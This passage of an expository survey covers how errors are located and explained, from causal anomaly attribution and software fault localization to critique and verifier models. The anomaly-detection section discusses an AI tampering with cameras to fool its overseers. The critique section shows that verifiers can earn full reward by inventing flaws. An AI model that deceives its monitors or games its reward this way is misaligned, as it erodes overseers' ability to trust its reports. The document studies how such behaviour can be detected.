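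Suppose a ride's distance determines its duration and its fare, and the fare determines the total charge. For ride B, a fare of about $17 would be normal for 4 miles, and a distance of about 2 miles would be normal for $10. The other two records can then settle the matter:

| Duration fits | Total charge fits | Simplest explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 miles | A $17 fare | The fare was about $17 and the record is wrong |
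| 4 miles | A $10 fare | The passenger really paid $10, so the pricing was different |
| 2 miles | A $10 fare | The ride was about 2 miles and the recorded distance is wrong |

"Simplest" means needing the fewest separate failures. In the top row, a real $10 fare would require both unusual pricing and an unusual total that happened to hide it.

The method works only if the graph is roughly right, no hidden factor affects two of the quantities, and anomalies are rare. The odd quantity must also affect something else in the graph. The total charge doesn't, so if it is odd, the method can't determine whether the passenger really paid it, and Suhr and colleagues show that even unlimited data wouldn't help. The recorded value must also not feed back into the process. A taximeter that calculates the fare from its own faulty distance reading would break this condition, because the recording mistake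 would change what the passenger pays.

Suhr and colleagues tested their program, CALI, on data from a physical test rig with known disturbances. Given the true causal graph, CALI ranked 90% of the root causes at the top for medium-strength disturbances. It did worse when it had to learn the graph from the data. Under strong disturbances on the test rig, a method that uses no causal graph beat it. On another real dataset with weaker disturbances, every method did poorly.

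They also ran CALI on 5,000 real New York taxi rides. One of the measurement anomalies was a recorded trip of 9.4 miles in 12 seconds. The mechanistic anomalies included two rides with a fare of $52, the city's flat rate for trips to or from JFK airport. Another was a $220 fare for a ride that lasted under a minute and covered no distance, which may have been fraud.

A large language model doesn't come with a causal graph like this, so finding out why it produced a flagged output takes experiments on the model itself.

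### Whether detectors avoid the need for explanations

Mechanistic anomaly detection is appealing partly because it can raise a flag without anyone having to understand the model. Ride B's score came from two averages, two standard deviations and a correlation, and Keenan and colleagues' method needs only the model and some trusted examples.

But somebody has to choose the trusted examples, and checking that their outputs are right isn't enough. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the user must also trust the way the model produced them. If answers that Bob got right by luck get into the trusted set, Bob's rule becomes part of what counts as normal. Their detector's performance fell only gradually, though, when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger as the attack.

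Even ARC's ideal detector, with a full formal explanation of normal behaviour, would raise false alarms. Suppose the overseers can only be sure that camera tampering accounts for less than one in 1,000 of the trusted cases. The detector can't distinguish tampering from a legitimate reason that is equally rare, so a cautious detector has to flag both.

Someone also has to decide what each flag means. CALI went further than most detectors by showing which quantity was odd and that the process behind it had changed. But it put the JFK flat rate and the possible fraud in the same category, and telling them apart required knowing the city's fare rules.

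ARC considers a similar problem with the vault more serious than the rare false alarms. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted example, then an AI system that stops a robber with a clever new defence has kept the diamond on camera for an unusual reason. The detector may flag this defence just as it would flag tampering with the cameras. As a possible remedy, ARC describes adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A clever defence makes both sensors read normally by keeping the diamond safe, while a thief has to fake each reading separately. A detector that could trace both readings to a shared cause would pass the defence and flag the theft, but it would need an explanation of how the readings arise.

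ARC has not yet built such a detector. In a more recent overview of ARC's work, one of its researchers lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan that is mostly on hold. He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, although many of his colleagues still think it is possible.

An overseer doesn't need to know the reason for a flag if the response to every flag is the same. Johnston and colleagues suggest discarding flagged training examples, which does little harm if there are plenty of others. Christiano suggests shutting a system down after a flag and retraining it on the flagged case, but he warns that this may not be enough when the stakes are high. The shutdown might cause a catastrophe, or the overseers might be unable to judge the case well enough to know what to train the system to do instead.

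## Software fault localization

A failing software test, like an anomaly flag, detects an error without locating it. It shows that a program printed 28 instead of 24, but not which line is at fault. Unlike the taxi company, programmers can rerun the program on other inputs as often as they like and record what it does each time. Fault localization is the branch of software engineering that uses such runs to find suspect lines.

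### Ranking lines by the tests that run them

Spectrum-based fault localization compares the lines that run in failing tests with the lines that run in passing ones. Suppose an online shop gives members 20% off and charges $5 for express delivery. A programmer writes:

| Line | Code |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | if member: |
| 2 | &nbsp;&nbsp;&nbsp;&nbsp;price = price − 2 |
| 3 | if express: |
| 4 | &nbsp;&nbsp;&nbsp;&nbsp;price = price + 5 |
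| 5 | print(price) |

Line 2 is wrong, because it takes off $2 instead of 20%. On a $10 order the two discounts are equal, so the fault doesn't always show:

| Test | Order | Lines that run | Should print | Prints | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $10, non-member, standard | 1, 3, 5 | 10 | 10 | Pass |
| B | $10, member, standard | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 8 | 8 | Pass |
| C | $30, member, standard | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 24 | 28 | Fail |
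| D | $50, member, express | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 45 | 53 | Fail |

For each line, let f be the number of failing tests that run it and p the number of passing tests that run it. F and P are the total numbers of failing and passing tests. Two well-known formulas for a line's suspiciousness are

Tarantula = (f/F) / (f/F + p/P)

Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + p))

| Line | f | p | Tarantula | Ochiai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
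| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 (faulty) | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Tarantula ranks line 4 first, although line 4 is correct. Only test D runs line 4, and that test fails because of line 2. Tarantula gives the full score to any line that runs in a failing test and in no passing test, even if most failing tests don't run it. Ochiai lowers the score of a line that some failing tests don't run, so it ranks line 2 first. Lines 1, 3 and 5 tie under both formulas because every test runs them.

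The ranking depends on the tests as well as the program. If the programmer replaces test B with a $10 express order from a non-member, line 4 runs in a passing test and line 2 no longer does. Both formulas then give line 2 a score of 1 and put it first. But if both failing tests are express orders from members and both passing tests are standard orders from non-members, lines 2 and 4 run in the same tests, and no formula based on these counts can give them different scores. If the programmer had left out the discount, the fault would be even harder to locate because there would be no faulty line to score.

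Good tests are often missing when a programmer most needs them, because developers tend to write the most revealing test after they have understood the bug. *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair* (Just, Parnin and colleagues, 2018) found that repair tools produced fewer correct patches, and took longer, with users' tests than with developers' tests. Experiments that use the developers' tests therefore overestimate how well such tools work.

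### Delta debugging

Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller introduced in 1999, looks for the part of an input that makes a program fail. It needs only a yes-or-no check, which it repeats on smaller and smaller inputs.

Suppose the shop's program crashes on a file of eight orders because orders 3 and 6 have the same order number, but nobody knows the cause yet. The procedure tries each half of the file, then smaller pieces, then the file with one piece left out. Whenever a smaller file still crashes the program, the procedure continues from that file. It skips any combination it has already tried.

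| Orders in the file | Crash? | Next move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4, then 5–8 | No, no | Split the file into pairs |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | No each time | Leave out one pair at a time |
| 3–8 | Yes | Discard 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 7, 8 | No | Keep 5 and 6 |
| 3–6 | Yes | Discard 7 and 8 |
| 3, 4, 5 and 6, each alone | No each time | Leave out one order at a time |
| 4, 5, 6 | No | Keep 3 |
| 3, 5, 6 | Yes | Discard 4 |
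| 3, 6 | Yes | Discard 5 and stop |

After 16 runs, two orders remain, and removing either one stops the crash. A binary search over prefixes would have stopped at order 6, where the crash first appears, and missed order 3. Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt reported in 2002 that their program had reduced a real input, an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser, to the one line responsible.

The result is a location in the input, so the programmer still has to find the code that mishandles duplicate order numbers. The same procedure can also search a list of changes to the code. If last week's version worked and today's crashes, the procedure can apply subsets of the week's changes until it finds a small set that causes the crash. This works only if the program gives the same result each time and most subsets produce a version that runs at all.

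### Whether a location helps a programmer

Researchers usually judge a ranking by how near the top it puts the faulty line. This assumes that a programmer who reaches the line will recognise the fault. *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) tested that assumption. Graduate students had to find one bug in a Tetris game and another in a program that reads XML files. Each student had Tarantula's ranked list for one of the bugs and only ordinary debugging tools for the other.

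The list made only the most skilled students faster, and only on the easier Tetris bug. In a follow-up, Parnin and Orso moved the faulty line up the list for one bug and down for the other, which made no significant difference. The students jumped between lines that looked relevant to their guesses about the cause instead of working through the list from the top. Of ten students who clicked on the faulty line, only one stopped searching there. The others continued for another ten minutes on average.

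The shop example suggests why knowing the location alone was not enough. "price = price − 2" would be correct in a shop with a $2 discount, so someone who sees only line 2 has no reason to suspect it. To recognize the fault, a programmer has to know what the discount should be and which prices reach the line. The study was small, with two bugs, about 6,800 lines of code and no professional programmers. Tarantula was also already nine years old, but a better formula would still have given the students only a list of lines.

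### Whether a location helps a language model

Language models now attempt many repairs themselves, and experiments are much easier to repeat on them than on students. In *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. They took the true fault locations from the developers' fixes, so a localization tool's mistakes could not affect the result. The model attempted each task once in each of 61 configurations, which differed in the files it saw and the functions and lines the prompt pointed out.

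| What the model received with the issue | Tasks repaired, out of 500 |
| --- | --- |
| No source code | 18 |
| The faulty files | 281 |
| The faulty files, with the exact lines marked | 282 |
| The faulty files, with the exact functions and lines marked | 299 |
| The same exact lines, plus related files and functions that a language model chose | 317 |

Sepidband and colleagues report that file-level localization improves repair 15- to 17-fold. But the model saw no code in the baseline, so the comparison mostly shows that a model can't patch code it hasn't seen. Once the model had the right files, adding the exact lines alone let it solve one more task, and adding both the exact functions and lines let it solve 18 more.

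There is no sign that marking the lines around the faulty ones helped the model. When the prompt also marked up to ten lines on either side, the model repaired fewer tasks than it did with no lines marked in 7 of 12 comparisons. The average loss was about three tasks and the largest was 21. The model attempted each task only once, so a loss of three could easily be chance. The difference between marking the wider range and marking only the exact lines was not statistically significant.

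Even when given the exact files, functions and lines, the model failed on 201 of the 500 tasks. A repair can be wrong even when it is made in the right place, as with a bug in the mathematics library SymPy. The library gave the distance between the points (2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) as 1 instead of √5 because it ignored the third coordinate. When the prompt named only the faulty function, the model correctly treated the missing coordinate as zero. When the prompt also listed related geometry functions, the model edited the same lines but misjudged what the code was supposed to do, and made the library refuse to compare such points.

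GPT-5-mini is a small model, and stronger ones repair more of these tasks. In *SHERLOC*, Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explanation also helps. Their system searches a code repository and reports a location, the suspected cause and an idea for the fix. They gave these reports to five repair models in two agent frameworks, and the share of tasks repaired rose by 4.4 percentage points on average. Reports about a different, randomly chosen bug made little difference, so the benefit came from the content of the reports.

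The benefit also depended on the report being right. Tamoyan and colleagues had another language model, which could see the developers' fix, grade each report. In one of the ten combinations of model and framework, the repair rate changed as follows:

| Grade of the report | Repaired without the report | Repaired with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 74.8% | 80.4% |
| Lower | 38.5% | 31.3% |

The bugs with poor reports were already harder, but the reports further worsened the results. A repair agent given a wrong explanation can therefore do worse than one given no explanation.

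Tamoyan and colleagues also found that when their system named exactly the right files, repair succeeded 82.5% of the time if it also covered every passage that needed editing, and 59.9% of the time if it didn't. This difference seems to conflict with the small gain that Sepidband and colleagues found from exact lines, but it probably arises because bugs that are easy to locate also tend to be easy to fix. Sepidband and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying the exact location for every bug, so their result better shows how much a precise location helps by itself.

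### Evidence that another program can check

A program verifier uses logic, rather than a handful of tests, to check whether a program can ever break a stated rule, but it may not locate the fault. When a check fails in Dafny, a language in which programmers write such rules into the code, the verifier reports the violated rule and one example of a path that breaks it. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization* that many different lines could be responsible for the same violation.

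In SV-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, a verifier that raises an alarm must also produce a witness, which describes how the program reaches the error. The alarm counts only if a separate tool, called a validator, can use the witness to confirm the error within 90 seconds. A witness can list every step and every variable's value, or it can be empty and indicate only that there is an error somewhere.

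Beyer, Kettl and Lemberger, in *Fault Localization on Verification Witnesses*, tested whether validators do better with less detail. In their example, a program should divide a number by its prime factors until 1 is left, but it divides by i + 1 instead of i, so given the number 2 it ends with 0. Their method writes this run as a list of equations and adds the requirement that the result be 1, which creates a contradiction. It then looks for the smallest sets of statements whose removal resolves the contradiction.

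Removing any one of three statements is enough: the faulty division, the line that reads the number, or the line that first sets i to 2. This shows that much of the run is irrelevant, though it doesn't single out the mistake. Keeping only the relevant statements and branches shortens the witness from 12 steps to 6.

Beyer and colleagues applied this to 21,356 witnesses from 14 verifiers, and localization worked on 10,127 of them. One validator, MetaVal, confirmed up to about a third more alarms with the shortened witnesses, depending on which verifier wrote them. But another validator, UAutomizer, confirmed up to 48% fewer after the most drastic cuts. When the method removed only the irrelevant variable values and kept the path, the largest drop was 10%.

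MetaVal passes the witness to other verification programs, which benefit from more freedom in how they search. For UAutomizer, cutting the witness may have removed details that ruled out useless branches. Some cuts left the witness empty, so the validator had to verify the whole program again. How much evidence a witness should contain therefore depends on the validator that uses it.

### Language models as fault locators

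Language models can often find a faulty line without tests, by comparing the code with a description of what it should do. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models for Novice Program Fault Localization*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on short programs like those beginners write. All six closed-source models beat the older spectrum-based methods, but those methods still found some faults that the models missed, so combining the two can help.

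The newest models find almost every fault in short programs. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted 610 single-line faults in solutions to programming puzzles, most under 25 lines long. Without running the code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna found 98.2% of the faults, the open-weight Qwen 3.8 found 98.8% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found 99.9%. Sol cost about $3 per thousand programs. In 192 of 195 sampled correct answers, the model also identified the planted fault in its explanation, so these models were rarely right for the wrong reason.

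The models knew in advance that each program contained exactly one bug, so the experiment does not measure their false alarm rate. When Daxerer and colleagues rewrote the programs in convoluted but equivalent ways, Luna and Qwen sometimes blamed a harmless line. In the two kinds of rewriting that caused the most trouble, about 70% of the new mistakes were on conditions with a double negation, such as "not (not (x > 3))". These conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. Because the models knew there was a bug and had to name one line, they may have picked the one that looked strangest. Letting them run the code removed most of these mistakes.

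Finding a fault in a large project is much harder. Tamoyan and colleagues' system, using an open-weight model from 2025, ranked the right file first for about 81% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. But the same model scored 58% from the issue text alone, with all file names hidden, because it had learned about these popular projects in training. From the text alone, it scored 85% on the widely used library scikit-learn but only 33% on less common projects, so the 81% figure probably overstates how well the system would do on a company's private code.

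Issues that include screenshots are even harder. In *MM-IssueLoc* (2026), a benchmark of such issues, the best system had no correct file among its first five suggestions in more than 60% of cases. That system used GPT-5.2, which is several versions behind the models that Daxerer and colleagues tested, so current systems may do better. But a better model wouldn't change the fact that a programming puzzle states exactly what the program should do, while a user's screenshot may show only that something looks wrong.

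### Applying these methods to other AI outputs

All of these methods apply to code written by an AI system just as they do to code written by a person. They are harder to apply to an essay, a diagnosis or the bakery solution.

The Tarantula and Ochiai formulas need the same lines of code to run in many tests. The bakery solution is a single piece of text, and asking the model again may produce seven steps instead of ten, in a different order, so there is no fixed step 4 whose passes and failures can be counted.

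Delta debugging is easier to adapt, because the prompt stays the same from run to run. Someone can delete one sentence of the prompt, collect 20 answers, and compare the error rate with the rate before the deletion. Repeating this with other sentences shows which parts of the prompt the error depends on but, as with the duplicate orders, it doesn't show what in the system mishandles them.

All of these methods also need a statement of what the right result is. Tests A to D each came with a correct price, and the alarms in SV-COMP concerned a formal rule. Even a loose description is useful. Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* that models located real Java bugs better when they also had the bug report. Silva and colleagues assume in their experiments that the formal rules are correct, but note that mistakes in the rules are common too.

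No one has an automatic check for most AI output, so a person or another model has to judge each answer. If that judge tends to reject answers for being long, a ranking method will count those rejections as failing tests and identify whatever the long answers have in common as the likely cause.

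## Critique models and right verdicts given for wrong reasons

A critique model reads an output and explains what is wrong with it. It may be the only practical way to get such an explanation for an essay, a diagnosis or a proof in ordinary language, which can't be checked by running tests. But the model can reach the right verdict and still give a wrong explanation, and how often this happens depends partly on its training.

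The simplest training method is imitation. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to write critiques of short summaries, then trained OpenAI's language models to write similar ones. In one example, the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. The models also learned to judge whether an answer had a flaw and whether a critique was valid. A model trained this way is unlikely to write a critique that none of those people would have written, which seriously limits its use for checking work that people can't.

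### Full reward for an invented flaw

Reinforcement learning can get past this limit. The model writes many critiques, a formula scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier of mathematical proofs this way at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Experts first gave each proof a score s. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. The verifier then read the problem and the proof, listed the issues it found and gave its own score s′. Its reward was

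R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 otherwise. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the listed issues exist. If experts had given the bakery solution a score of 0, three possible responses would earn these rewards:

| What the verifier writes | s′ | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 4 misreads "in all", which ruins the answer | 0 | 1 |
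| Step 7 subtracts wrongly (it doesn't) | 0 | 1 |
| Step 4 misreads "in all", but this is a minor slip | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A verifier that reaches the right verdict by inventing a mistake in step 7 gets the same reward as one that finds the real mistake, and twice the reward of one that finds the real mistake but underrates its severity. The verifier still has to distinguish good proofs from bad ones, but it can do so from any cue that works, such as a rushed style, and then make up a reason.

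### Checking the critique as well as the verdict

Shao and colleagues' remedy was a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed issues exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses from 0 to 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict these grades. Its own grade, R_meta, then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

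The invented mistake in step 7 now earns nothing, provided the meta-verifier notices that the subtraction is correct.

With this reward, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores for the proofs were no more accurate than before, so measuring only the accuracy of the verdicts would have missed the change. However, the same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the grades. The verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that this particular model accepts, so the true improvement could be smaller.

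Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, used a similar reward, but their meta-verifier could compare the verifier's reasons with the experts' account of each proof's errors. They trained one verifier on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons, then tested both on 94 new proofs. The first rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs and the second 72.1%, with almost the same false alarm rate. This suggests that rewarding good reasons can also improve verdicts, although the difference is fewer than five proofs.

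A meta-verifier is useful only if checking a named flaw is easier than finding one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested this on research-level mathematics with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model's AUROC was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged whether one named error was real and serious. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes an article in The Economist that reports similar evidence from economics. In an experiment, Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University found that AI made it easier to check a suspected flaw in a theory paper, but did not reliably replace the human judgment needed to find the flaw.

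Nie and colleagues built a system, OSVerify, around this difference. A proposer divides the solution into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each. A validator then labels each proposed error as not real, minor or substantial, and one substantial error is enough to reject the solution.

The danger is that false alarms add up. Suppose the proposer makes 30 false claims about a sound solution and the validator wrongly confirms 1% of such claims. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it confirms at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. A more thorough proposer therefore needs a more reliable validator. Nie and colleagues set a threshold on the validator's confidence that kept the false alarm rate at or below 5%, which gave these detection rates with gpt-oss-120b:

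| Method | Putnam competition problems | Research-level problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated verdicts on the whole solution | 38% | 36% |
| Proposer and validator | 70% | 58% |
| Proposer and specially trained validator | 90% | 62% |

They already knew the right verdicts when they set these thresholds. Anyone using the system on new problems would have to estimate a threshold in advance, and might get more false alarms or miss more errors. Outside the benchmark, the system reviewed 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints and found mistakes in all of them that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked.

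False alarms add up more slowly when they aren't independent. Kong and colleagues ran their final verifier eight times on each proof and rejected the proof if any run did. This raised the detection rate from 77% to 85%, but raised the false alarm rate only from 18.6% to 20.6%. Eight independent runs would have rejected about four-fifths of the sound proofs, so the runs must mostly have rejected the same ones.

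### Critiques with a checkable witness

The validator is another language model and can be wrong too. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need to trust it by requiring every critique to include a witness, which is evidence that someone can check without understanding the whole answer. SV-COMP similarly requires witnesses for alarms about programs.

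Suppose an answer relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. A critique that calls this claim false is easier to check if it adds that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The checker then only has to confirm the arithmetic, rather than work out whether the claim is false. A critique could also cite a failing test, a mistake in one line of algebra, or two lines that contradict each other.

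In Marro and colleagues' scheme, a verifier with a limited budget examines each witness and upholds it, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. If the verifier never upholds an invalid witness, an upheld critique proves that the answer contains an error. If no critique is upheld, the answer may still contain an error that these critics missed or that the verifier couldn't confirm within its budget. In the experiments, eight language models wrote mathematics questions and criticised one another's answers. A panel of models ruled on each disputed critique, and people decided the cases where the panel disagreed.

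A witness proves that an error is real, but not that it matters. In the bakery solution, "30 is an eighth of 240, not a sixth" proves that step 2 contains an error, but the error is harmless. Someone still has to judge whether an error is minor or substantial, as Nie and colleagues' validator does, and there may be no quick calculation for that.

Some mistakes also have no short witness. Marro and colleagues cite subjective judgments and existence claims made without an example. They do allow a critique to object that an answer omits a necessary step, but how much an author may omit depends on the reader.

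### Flaws that a model can detect but not describe

A model might also recognise a bad answer without being able to write a useful critique of it. Saunders and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in 2022, by putting three abilities on the same scale:

- G (generator) is the average quality of one answer from the model.
- D (discriminator) is the average quality when the model writes two answers, rates how likely each is to be flawed, and the experimenters keep the one with the better rating.
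- C (critique) is the average quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, a person judges how valid and serious the critiques are, and the experimenters keep the answer with the less serious flaw.

Suppose a model's answers are right 60% of the time, so G is 60%. In 36% of pairs both answers are right, in 16% both are wrong, and in the other 48% only one is right, so the choice matters only in those pairs. If the model's ratings pick the right answer in three-quarters of them, D is 36% + 36% = 72%. If its critiques lead to the right answer in five-eighths of them, C is 36% + 30% = 66%.

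The gap between D and C is then 6 points. A positive gap means the model's ratings separate good answers from bad ones better than its critiques do. Some of the information behind the ratings does not reach the person reading the critiques.

Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap on summaries and on a form of the satisfiability problem, but a negative gap on addition and on a reading comprehension test. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same from their smallest model to their largest, so they had no evidence that larger models would close it. Their models were much weaker than current ones, and they trained them only by imitation.

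Neither sign of the gap is easy to interpret. A positive gap might arise because the discriminator recognises the style of a person whose summaries were often flawed, in which case it has no particular flaw to describe. A negative gap can arise because a person checks the critiques but not the ratings. In the addition task, the model could call a digit wrong almost at random, and the check would reject the critique if it was false.

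### How often the reason for rejecting a proof is right

Kong and colleagues measured the match between verdicts and reasons more directly, with a benchmark called VerifierBench. It contains 888 proofs that language models wrote for university-level problems. Experts marked the errors throughout each proof, because the first error is often a trivial slip followed by a more serious one. They also separated fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix.

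Each model under test gave a verdict and its reasons, and gpt-oss-120b compared these with the experts' account. Human experts agreed with 96.7% of its comparisons. Across 11 models, the average detection rate was 57.5%, and the average correct-reason rate was 12.3 points lower, at 45.2%. About a fifth of the correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete reason. The models differed greatly:

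| Model | Sound proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the experts' reason | Share of correct rejections with the experts' reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 21.1% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 92% |

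Out of 100 invalid proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected about 73, but its reason didn't match the experts' for 18 of those. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 38, and its reason didn't match for three. An author whose proof Opus rejects can therefore be fairly confident that the stated flaw is real. GPT-5.5 would be more useful to an editor who needs to keep bad proofs out.

The false alarms help explain the difference. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 sound proofs, and in 94 of them it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a serious error. A verifier this strict will also reject some invalid proofs over something harmless and get the verdict right by luck.

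The table allows a rough check of how much luck was involved. Opus failed to give the experts' reason for 65 of every 100 invalid proofs but still rejected three of those 65, or about 4%. This is close to its false alarm rate on sound proofs, so ordinary false alarms could account for nearly all of its rejections for wrong reasons. GPT-5.5 failed to give the experts' reason for 45 of every 100 and rejected 18 of those, or 40%, which is about twice its false alarm rate. The excess may arise because invalid proofs contain more small slips to object to, or because the model found part of the real problem but described it too incompletely to count as a match.

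These rates describe difficult cases, because Kong and colleagues selected plausible proofs on which an automatic verifier kept changing its verdict and removed those that were easy to judge. Newer models may also do better. The more recent models in Daxerer and colleagues' debugging experiment were rarely right for the wrong reason, although their task was easier.

### Differences between subjects

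The gap also depends on the subject, as the best results on Recchia and colleagues' FindTheFlaws datasets show:

| Material | Verdict (F1) | Error identified (accuracy) | Error identified by human experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 0.69 | – |
| University mathematics | 0.87 | 0.87 | – |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
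| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program by faulty reasoning | – | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Law, sentence by sentence | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The difference between the first two columns of scores is not the share of right verdicts given for wrong reasons. For the example verifier from the first section, which read 100 flawed and 100 sound solutions, subtracting the correct-reason rate of 55% from the F1 of 0.86 gives 31 points, but the true gap is 25. With that caution, scores on the university mathematics questions do not drop, so the gap isn't inevitable.

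The lowest score, 0.401, is for arguments that reach the right verdict about a program but misdescribe what is wrong with it. Recchia and colleagues looked through common failures and found that both models and people often missed subtle errors in these arguments. A checker that sees an impossible answer like −5 rolls knows to look for a mistake, but here the conclusion is right, so it gives no sign of one. This matters for oversight because a checker that is right for the wrong reason produces this kind of argument, and the next checker will find the error hard to catch.

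The interval printed beside the 0.401 is a copy of the one for medical questions, so the figure's actual margin of error is unclear. With 294 arguments, it would be about six points either way. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025.

### When experts disagree about the error

The low human scores suggest that experts may disagree about what is wrong. If they do, a critique that doesn't match one expert's account may still be right, which is an objection to all these measurements.

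On the science questions, Recchia and colleagues showed OpenAI's o3 model both the flawed solution and the correct one, and asked it for the first error. Its answer matched the question writers' account 78.5% of the time, while the best model without the correct solution scored 69.1%. If 78.5% is close to the highest score anyone could expect, ambiguity explains about 21 of the 31 points that model lost, and only about nine come from errors it should have found. Ambiguity appears to be a smaller problem on the mathematics questions, where o3 matched 90.5% of the accounts.

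The reply is less convincing for VerifierBench. When Opus rejected an invalid proof, it matched the experts' account 92% of the time, which would be very unlikely if those accounts were arbitrary. But Opus rejected few proofs, and these may have been the ones with blatant errors that any two experts would agree on. The 96.7% agreement figure doesn't settle the question, because it measures how often people and gpt-oss-120b agree on whether two descriptions match, not whether a second expert would have blamed the same step.

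So part of the measured gap probably comes from the answer key. A better test would have several experts annotate each flawed output independently, and would count a critique as right if it matches any expert's explanation that the other experts accept on reflection. This would be expensive, but would distinguish critiques that name a different real flaw from those that invent one.

### Finding the error with the right solution in view

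Having the correct solution doesn't always make the mistake easy to find. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked language models for the first wrong step in solutions to school problems and to harder competition-style problems. They compared three conditions:

| Model and problems | No correct solution | Correct solution supplied | Correct solution rewritten to follow the wrong one |
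| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, school | 54% | 64% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, harder | 39% | 44% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, school | 50% | 62% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, harder | 24% | 40% | 48% |

The correct solution often uses a different method from the wrong one. In one example, the wrong solution had six steps and used an unknown x, while the correct one had three steps and no x, so a checker couldn't compare them line by line. In the third condition, a model first rewrote the correct solution to follow the wrong one as closely as possible, changing only what needed correction. The error is then usually at the first point where the rewritten solution differs from the wrong one.

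This works only if the rewritten steps are mathematically valid. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in solving problems, often left the original mistake in place and added false steps later to reach the right final answer. Its accuracy on the school problems fell from 45% to 19%. Although it could solve these problems well by itself, solving a problem was only weakly related, across all the models, to finding the error in someone else's attempt.

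Models also tended to place misreadings of the question later than they occurred. In the bakery solution, a checker with this tendency would place the error after step 4, closer to where the number of rolls becomes impossible. All these models are now old, and current ones would surely score higher on school problems. But comparing two solutions that take different routes remains difficult when the problems get harder.

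### Planted errors in research papers

Some recent results on research papers look much better than those on proofs. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) had AI systems write 1,000 economics papers about public policies and needed an automatic way to check them. They compiled a catalogue of research errors, called CRED, and measured the share of known errors that AI verifiers detect. Early reasoning models detected about 30%. Eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models detected about five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%.

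The 99% detection rate applies to papers with a single error. Verifiers detect a smaller share when a paper contains several, and their confidence scores are too unreliable to show which papers a person can safely leave unchecked. Precision, the share of reported errors that are real, also matters because a model could detect nearly every error by reporting a large number of possible ones. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested precision on the older Codex 5.5, so the 99% has no matching figure for false alarms.

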